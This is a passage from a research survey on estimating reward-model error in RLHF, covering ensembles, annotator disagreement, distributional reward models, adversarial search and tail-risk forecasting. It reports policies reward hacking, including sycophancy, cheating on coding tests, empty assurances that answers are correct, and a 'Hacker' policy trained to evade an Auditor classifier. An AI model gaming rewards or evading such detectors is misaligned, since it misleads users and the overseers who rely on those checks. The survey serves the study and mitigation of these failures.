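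The ensemble's predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated overall. Calibration reflects total uncertainty, including noise in human choices, and that noise was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that disagreement is meant to measure.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared one pretrained model. They thought that staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed but limits variety among the members. They tested the ensemble only on summarization and before any optimization, and their test could not detect errors that the ensemble shared with the model used as ground truth.

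### Two verdicts in 2023

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles could reduce overoptimization. They labelled the training comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Most of the results come from ensembles of five reward models with 44 million parameters each.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance produced no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when some labels were flipped. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones.

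Under PPO, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce performance. Ahmed and colleagues, also using a synthetic gold model, later got similar gold scores from three full reward models and from their three heads, which take less compute.

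Coste and colleagues also tracked the disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The penalty evidently keeps the policy to outputs the members agree on, which protects against errors made by individual members but not errors they all share.

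Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion a few months later. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained models five times, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. The resulting 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

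Ensembles also revealed more error when their members came from different pretraining runs. For summarization with the largest reward models, the summaries selected by best-of-64 scored 2.88 on average under the reward model that selected them. They averaged 2.63 under other reward models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 under those from different runs. An ensemble from a single pretraining run would therefore have shown less than half of the drop in score found across runs.

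Varied pretraining also gave better policies. On the same task, as measured by a larger reward model's scores, best-of-64 beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with an ensemble from five runs. The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The next table gives the larger model's score for chatbot answers after training against the smallest reward models.

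| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, one pretraining run | Ensemble, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The values in all three columns fall at the weakest penalty, but those for the ensemble with varied pretraining fall least. With the largest reward models, the scores of both ensembles were still rising at a penalty of 0.01.

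Even in the varied ensembles, the members shared flaws. After training, about half of chatbot answers were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against individual members produced much the same changes, so disagreement among them gave little warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves outputs so far from the training data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

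### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold model defined what was correct, so if it scored long answers higher, a proxy that learned to do the same was right by definition. The flipped labels added only random noise, whereas human labels contain consistent biases, such as slightly favoring longer summaries, that every ensemble member can learn and exaggerate.

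The results also depended on how each paper checked for reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues read the outputs, measured their length, and counted lists and numbers, which can expose a flaw that the proxy and the gold model share. They also had a separate language model that had not seen the preference data judge the outputs, and this revealed more reward hacking than the reward model trained on that data did. They trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the scores over a fixed number of training steps.

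The studies also disagree about the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was the best rule or close to it in most cases, and that the minimum was generally worse. Both studies' results make sense if caution helps mainly when individual errors are large. Coste and colleagues used very small reward models and noisy labels, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller reward models on summarization.

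### RewardUQ

By 2026 many papers had used some kind of uncertainty-aware reward model, but most had tried only one method. RewardUQ, released in February 2026, compared four under the same conditions:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of 8 adapters
- 20 random dropout masks applied to one model trained with DPO
- a Bayesian linear head, without the σ′ weights to save computation

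The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. The researchers trained on three preference datasets and tested on the original RewardBench.

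Each method puts an interval around every score, equal to the score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes:

(confident and correct) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where a is the accuracy and the numerators are shares of all pairs. A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46. A model whose intervals always overlap scores zero.

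The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better on Skywork than on general-purpose Qwen3, where the adapter and dropout methods beat them. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

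Expected calibration error was typically below 0.1. The comparable error for the interval bounds was below 0.01 for the two models examined most closely and usually below 0.04 elsewhere, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads at 32 billion parameters. The bound error penalizes only intervals that are too narrow, so a method could reach zero by making every interval very wide. The intervals were built by multiplying the uncertainty by 2 for the heads and dropout but by 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so a developer can't read these uncertainties directly as errors in points.

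RewardUQ left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training. Its results therefore don't show whether the intervals would still contain the true reward after a policy had optimized against the scores.

### A crowd of evaluators

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) tested a varied group under long optimization. The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics problems. A language model, rather than a trained reward model, read each solution and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of that probability. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the real answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of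 empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or repeated the answer over and over.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Because these came from different developers, they differed from one another far more than five training runs of T5 would. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities is also a fairly cautious way to combine them. If three evaluators give a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given 31%.

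The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. The experiment covers one task and one way of combining the evaluators, and it didn't test taking their minimum score. Still, it shows that a policy can find errors shared by models from four different families.

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts. Accuracy remained stable through the extended training when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

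## Disagreement among annotators

Every member of an ensemble learns from human labels, so a developer also needs to know how reliable those labels are. One check is to have several people label the same pair of answers, and they often disagree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for comparing summaries and 73% for general instructions.

### Why people choose differently

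Some disagreement is noise, such as when an annotator has no opinion but picks an answer anyway. Asking the same person twice reveals this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found 44 cases in one dataset where an annotator gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A reward model that gives this reply the average score, 53, differs from all three labels but is not necessarily wrong.

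Annotators also disagree because their values and tastes differ. If one likes brief answers and another likes detailed ones, neither has made a mistake. Whether the reward model's score is wrong depends on what the designers want. A single score for each answer can be correct if the true reward is average satisfaction across users, but it will be wrong for somebody if each answer should suit the person who asked.

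An underspecified task leaves out information that annotators need. If a user asks for a meeting summary without saying whether its readers attended, annotators will make different assumptions. The reward model can't recover the missing information, but it still makes an error if it strongly favors one reading, because a clarifying question might serve the user better.

Disagreement is most dangerous when annotators have unequal expertise. Suppose four laypeople and a physician compare two medical answers, and only the physician notices that the answer the others prefer contains a harmful dose. The majority label is then wrong. A reward model that reproduces it makes a real proxy error, but its measured accuracy goes up.

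When annotators split four to one, a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the dissenter was careless or knew more than the others. To find out, the developer needs to repeat questions to the same person, collect the annotators' reasons, or learn about their backgrounds.

Annotator noise can shift ratings in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the difference in ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether removing the most inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

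### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy of even a perfect reward model. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the more popular of two answers. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect reward model predicts that an annotator will choose the popular answer, and this prediction is correct with probability p.

Suppose any two annotators agree 75% of the time on every pair of responses, and each independently picks the more popular response with probability p. Then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.854, so a reward model can predict an individual annotator's choices with at most about 85% accuracy.

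Now suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half. They agree on all of the first half and 50% of the second, so the agreement rate is again 75%. But the best possible accuracy is also 75%, because no model can predict the random labels better than chance.

To see the general relationship, write p = (1 + m)/2, where the margin m runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Agreement on the pair is then (1 + m²)/2, and the best accuracy is (1 + m)/2. The agreement rate fixes the average of m², but the ceiling depends on the average of m. For an agreement rate A, the ceiling can lie anywhere from

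A to (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

Annotators agreed 73% of the time on general instructions, so the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on their labels is between 73% and 84%. A model with 73% accuracy on such data could be at that limit or as much as 11 points below it.

Collecting more labels per pair helps show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. Suppose each pair has four labels and two annotators agree 75% of the time. If all pairs were equally noisy, 9% would split two-two. If half were unanimous and half were coin flips, 19% would. The ceiling on the reward model's measured accuracy can also change if the test compares the model with a panel's majority vote instead of one annotator. With panels of five, the ceiling is about 98% in the equally noisy case but still 75% in the mixed case.

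Estimates of the ceiling are easily inflated. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, uses the average share of five raters who sided with the majority on each pair, which is 74.1%. The paper describes this as comparing one rater with the other four, but the formula includes the rater's own vote in the majority. Five people flipping coins would average 69% by the same formula. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring predictions against the other.

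In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen listeners compared each pair of clips from commercial text-to-speech systems. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of listeners sided with it, but the majorities of two random halves of the listeners agreed only 53% of the time. On a dataset with more audible flaws, the corresponding figures were 88.7% and 81%. If the same holds for text, a ceiling measured on a weak starting policy's outputs will be too high for a policy that produces uniformly good ones.

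### Ten causes of divided preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets whose individual labels had not been public before. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone was close to indifferent.

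The researchers read samples of these divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
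| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from taste or ambiguity rather than carelessness. These categories are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they sorted the same examples.

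Standard reward models mostly failed to distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. One model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Optimizing against this model would push a policy toward the answer one group prefers almost as strongly as toward an answer everyone prefers.

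Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify a strongly divided pair. They measured how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than an undivided one, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models that output a single score, including two large public ones, got 40% to 49%. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label didn't help. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each answer reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy. Another, which predicted how many annotators would give each rating, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer who used either of these two models to flag divided pairs would still miss many.

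### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the idea of predicting a spread of rewards in *Distributional Preference Learning*. By "hidden context" they mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 point each when it includes information about grants for low-income students, which they find slightly annoying. The other 20% gain 10 points each. Including the information is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it. The reward model therefore learns to score it low, even though every annotator reported their own preference correctly.

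Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, standard reward modeling ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. They also prove that no algorithm can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using such comparisons, which record what people prefer but not how strongly.

Their method predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

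Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If answer a leads by one point and both standard deviations are 1, the chance is 76%. If both are 3, it is 59%. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most likely. An answer that often loses to weak alternatives and often beats strong ones gets a large s. The spread is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, not the epistemic kind that ensembles measure. A second version of the method replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a set of evenly spaced reward levels.

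One test used a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with the criterion for each pair hidden. Each reward model then received pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
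|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Reward levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the mean of the predicted distribution made the result worse. Ranking them by a pessimistic percentile improved it, because this penalizes answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. The answers themselves explained 63% and 53% of the variation in reward for the two sets of labels separately, but only 41% when the sets were combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning of hidden context. The experiment only compared scores on prepared answers, so it doesn't show how well the pessimistic ranking would work once a policy had optimized against it.

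A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half the annotators rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, the best normal fit has a broad peak at 3, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts distributions that can have several peaks, and its predictions for HelpSteer2 answers had several peaks more often when annotators were more divided.

### Allowing for unreliable annotators

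Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, deal with unequal expertise by adding a reliability factor c to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(c · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

The factor c depends on the annotator's background, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. An annotator with a large c nearly always picks the better answer, one with c = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative c tends to pick the worse answer. The method estimates c and the rewards together and gives a confidence interval for each reward. In simulations that satisfied the model's assumptions, intervals with a 95% target covered the true reward 92% to 95% of the time.

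They then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from real annotators and ran a pessimistic version of best-of-n, which used the lower end of each interval in place of the score. A separate reward model supplied the gold scores. The pessimistic version selected answers with higher gold scores at every n, but only by 0.7% to 2.2%. It also did little to stop overoptimization. From n = 40 to n = 128, the gold score fell from 294.7 to 244.3 with ordinary best-of-n, and from 299.8 to 249.7 with the pessimistic version.

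One likely reason is that the model assumes all annotators share a single reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. A group with different values would therefore appear unreliable.

### When annotators agree on the wrong answer

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that even unanimous annotators may all be mistaken. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time, more than is typical for preference data, and a reward model that prefers the wrong answer matches 90% of the labels. A developer who discards low-agreement pairs would keep this pair, and a method that judges annotators by how well they match the consensus would give less weight to the 10% who were right.

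Methods that penalize disagreement can look better in simulation than they would with annotators who share the same errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers the reward where annotators differ, and tests this with three simulated annotators. One is accurate, one consistently has a mild preference for the trap states, and one rates those states erratically, so the annotators disagree there by design. If all three had shared the same preference to the same degree, the measured disagreement would have been close to zero.

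Real annotators share some biases, and a bias toward confident tone is among the best documented. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers' own labels are not a neutral standard, but it is hard to attribute these opposite results to ordinary noise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar bias against uncertain language in datasets used for RLHF, which may help explain why reward models give lower scores to correct answers that begin with a hedge.

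The evidence on flattery is more mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 804 people conflicts in which an online community had judged the user in the wrong. Participants who read a reply siding with the user rated its quality about 9% higher than those who read a reply that didn't. The result was the same for another 800 people who discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot. Labels collected from users would therefore tend to favor flattery. The online community had no stake in the conflicts and reached the opposite verdict, which suggests that uninvolved annotators may favor flattery less.

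In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), annotators showed no such preference, choosing the more flattering of two otherwise similar answers about half the time. The flattery in that study was more blatant, such as praise for the user's insightful question, and it concerned opinions on general topics rather than the user's own behavior.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did find that annotators preferred structured answers. In a sample of reward model training data where only one of two answers used a list or similar formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In a separate test, reward models matched the human majority on structure about 85% of the time, more often than on any other feature examined. This would normally count as good calibration, but if the annotators were mistaking tidy formatting for quality, a reward model with the same bias would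 get the same result. As with errors shared by a whole ensemble, detecting such a bias requires outside evidence, such as a test of whether readers learn more from a list than from the same content in prose.

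## Adversarial search for errors

Most of the methods described so far measure error on outputs from the starting policy or an existing dataset. In an adversarial search, the developer looks for outputs that the reward model overrates. The developer can rewrite test answers without changing their meaning, ask people to try to fool the reward model (red-teaming), or train a policy to produce bad outputs that score highly.

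### What a search can prove

If a search finds an output that the reward model overrates by eight points, the worst-case error is at least eight points. The error could be just as large when the search finds nothing, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places. A failed search is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if one existed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward model has a serious flaw. If the search would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing still leaves a 44% chance.

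*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak search can wrongly suggest that a reward model recognizes nonsense. The researchers tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random gibberish scored −3.4 on average, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.5, and none of the random sequences beat the reference answer to its prompt. But when they trained a language model to search for high-scoring gibberish, the better of two versions averaged 43.8, and all 800 of its outputs beat the reference answers.

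Researchers can measure how thorough a search is by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this with 24 medical models. The language model found the planted flaw in 23 of them, or 96% (95% interval: 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of its type. This rate applies to real flaws only if they resemble the planted ones, which can't include types of flaw that nobody has thought of.

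A limit from a failed search also covers only the attacks it tried. *HERALD* (2026) audited a reward for AI systems that search for documents and cite them. Two kinds of attack never succeeded on 593 questions, which the paper correctly reports as a success rate of at most 0.50% rather than zero. A subtler attack on the same reward, involving misattributed citations, succeeded up to 6.7% of the time.

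*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that optimizing for failures shows where a model fails but not how probable those failures are under ordinary use. For example, the gibberish proves that the reward model's worst-case error is huge, but a normal starting policy would almost never write it, so best-of-n would be very unlikely to select it.

### Rewording the test

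Rewriting an answer can expose an error without any new gold labels. If two versions of an answer deserve the same reward but their scores differ by four points, at least one of the scores is wrong by two points or more.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the original RewardBench. Some followed templates, such as adding quotation marks, some imitated natural variation, such as paraphrases and typos, and some targeted code, mathematics and safety prompts. Because a change like a typo can make an answer slightly worse, they mostly altered both answers in a pair and checked whether the better one still scored higher.

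In a test of ten leading reward models, models of all types and sizes lost accuracy when their inputs were transformed, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, correct and incorrect answers always present the final result in different formats. Swapping the formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

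Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original test | Standard, transformed test | With penalty, original test | With penalty, transformed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
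| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new model did worse on the original test in every category but better on the transformed test in every category except safety. The penalty used only paraphrases, yet it also reduced the damage from very different transformations. When the researchers optimized against each model, a language model judge preferred the outputs obtained with the new one in up to 59% of comparisons, although a developer relying on the original test would have chosen the other model.

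The accuracy drops could understate the problem, because nobody tuned the transformations to a particular reward model. Accuracy also misses the cases where a transformation left the ranking intact but changed the scores drastically, which can destabilize reinforcement learning. However, several transformations alter the prompt, which a policy can't do. An accuracy drop on those shows that the reward model is brittle, but not that a policy could exploit it.

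### Red-teaming by people

Human red-teamers can try ideas that no template includes. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors working by hand took 20 minutes on average to find a text that fooled a learned classifier, and 13 minutes with a software tool. After the researchers trained the classifier on the texts that had fooled it, finding a new one by hand took 44 minutes.

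The extra time shows that the training helped, but not how many failures remained. That time also depends on the searcher, as the effect of the tool shows. Reinforcement learning can make far more attempts than a team of contractors. Red-teaming results are also hard to compare across systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites an earlier analysis, which concluded that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison.

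### Training a policy to fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search with a method called Adv-RM. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize

target model's score − λ × second reward model's score

with λ well above 1. The output must also beat the starting policy's average score under the target model. The second reward model stands in for a human who would notice that the output is bad.

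The researchers attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

| Target | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary overoptimization | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

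Each target model had a different weakness, such as giving high scores to repetitive, partly nonsensical or unpunctuated text, and attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. For the 70B model, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks, but an LLM judge confirmed only 24%, so a developer who used the LLM judge for gold labels would have missed most of the failures.

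To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. In RLHF, policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. RewardBench accuracy barely reflected the repair, rising only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

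*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that the reward model with the most adversarial training had a worse loss on held-out data than the one with none, but produced better policies.

Adv-RM fails after two rounds, but this shows only that the repaired model resists Adv-RM. Like ensemble disagreement, the attack can't easily find errors that both reward models share, as the researchers acknowledge. The search heavily penalizes outputs that the second model scores highly, so it would steer away from these shared errors, while ordinary RLHF would steer toward them.

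### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARA, a two-stage method for detecting bad outputs using the reward model's internal activations instead of a second model's score.

In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognize its exploits. The Auditor takes the reward model's activations as input and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

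score + λ log A − KL penalty

so it gains by evading detection. As examples of exploits, the Auditor's training data includes Hacker answers that outscore the human-preferred answer but whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

The second stage is ordinary RLHF with the score multiplied by A^γ. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. (This works only for positive scores, since shrinking a negative score would raise it.)

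The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The retrained model is a reward model trained on the Hacker's outputs but used in RLHF without an Auditor.

| Measure | Starting policy | Ordinary PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained model | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

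ARA reduced all three problems the most, and in the sycophancy test it kept almost all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. It still left cheating at nearly five times the starting rate.

Exploits also transferred between domains. Training a Hacker only to cheat on coding tests raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised coding-test cheating from 4.2% to 28.3%. A search confined to one known flaw can therefore reveal problems in other domains.

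Detection transferred less evenly. It was measured by AUC, the chance that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfers between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfers to or from coding. ARA trained on sycophancy lowered cheating from 61.3% to 48.2%, while ARA trained on coding lowered it to 19.6%.

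The average AUC within domains was 0.82. Beigi and colleagues also report that the Auditor misclassified fewer than 9% of genuine answers and fewer than 9% of exploits in each domain. Those error rates imply an AUC above 0.82, so the two results presumably come from different test sets.

The researchers knew all three flaws in advance, so they could check the results. They warn that ARA may miss failures caused by the preference data, such as a bias that the annotators share. They also keep the Auditor fixed during RLHF, arguing that the Hacker has already tested it harder than normal training would. This argument again depends on how thorough the search was.

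### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

A developer can also try to extrapolate from a sample that contains no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by estimating how close each test query comes to causing one. Let p be the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior. They convert p to a risk score

ψ = −log(−log p)

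and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share S scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The original paper prints log n − b, which is a sign error.) The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose one query in 100 has p above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has p above 0.1%. Between the two, −log p drops by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line continues, −log p drops by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. One query in 100,000 would then have p above about 2%.

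Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were very large.

Estimating a small p by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need 10 to 20 times fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the language model and reweight the results. They also show that one answer per query is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

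The forecast is reliable only if the tail stays straight and the test queries include the kinds that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real prompts marked as toxic, with p as the chance that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for just 2,050 others. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the language model to make its tail easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in their two main tests.

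### When a policy seeks the tail

These studies forecast failures of language models, but a developer could fit the same kind of line to a reward model's largest measured errors. If the reward model overrates one output in 100 by more than two points and one in 1,000 by more than three, a straight line predicts that it overrates one in 10,000 by more than four. Best-of-n draws only from the starting policy, so the forecast could help a developer choose n if the sample includes the worst kinds of error.

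Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of outputs, so the forecast no longer applies, even with a KL penalty. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can have arbitrarily different tails at a large enough scale, however small the KL divergence between them. Jones and colleagues also did not test adversaries that adapt to the model, and a policy in training is effectively such an adversary to the reward model.

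*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds a similar difference between the two optimization methods. For a class of heavy-tailed rewards, it shows that the reward from best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of log n, whereas KL-penalized training has no such protection against catastrophic Goodhart. A developer could refit the line to new outputs as training proceeds, but each forecast would be based on a policy that further training then changes.

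## Scoring the starting policy's own outputs before training

An adversarial search can find outputs that the reward model badly overrates, but it doesn't show whether optimization will make them common. To predict that, a developer can sample the starting policy, sort its outputs into kinds (for example correct, flattering and weak answers), and compare the kinds' average scores. Whoever sorts the outputs has to recognize the unwanted kind, but doesn't have to measure the true reward on the same scale as the score. The comparison can therefore expose a bias shared by all the annotators and ensemble members, as long as the person sorting doesn't share it.

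### Which outputs become more common

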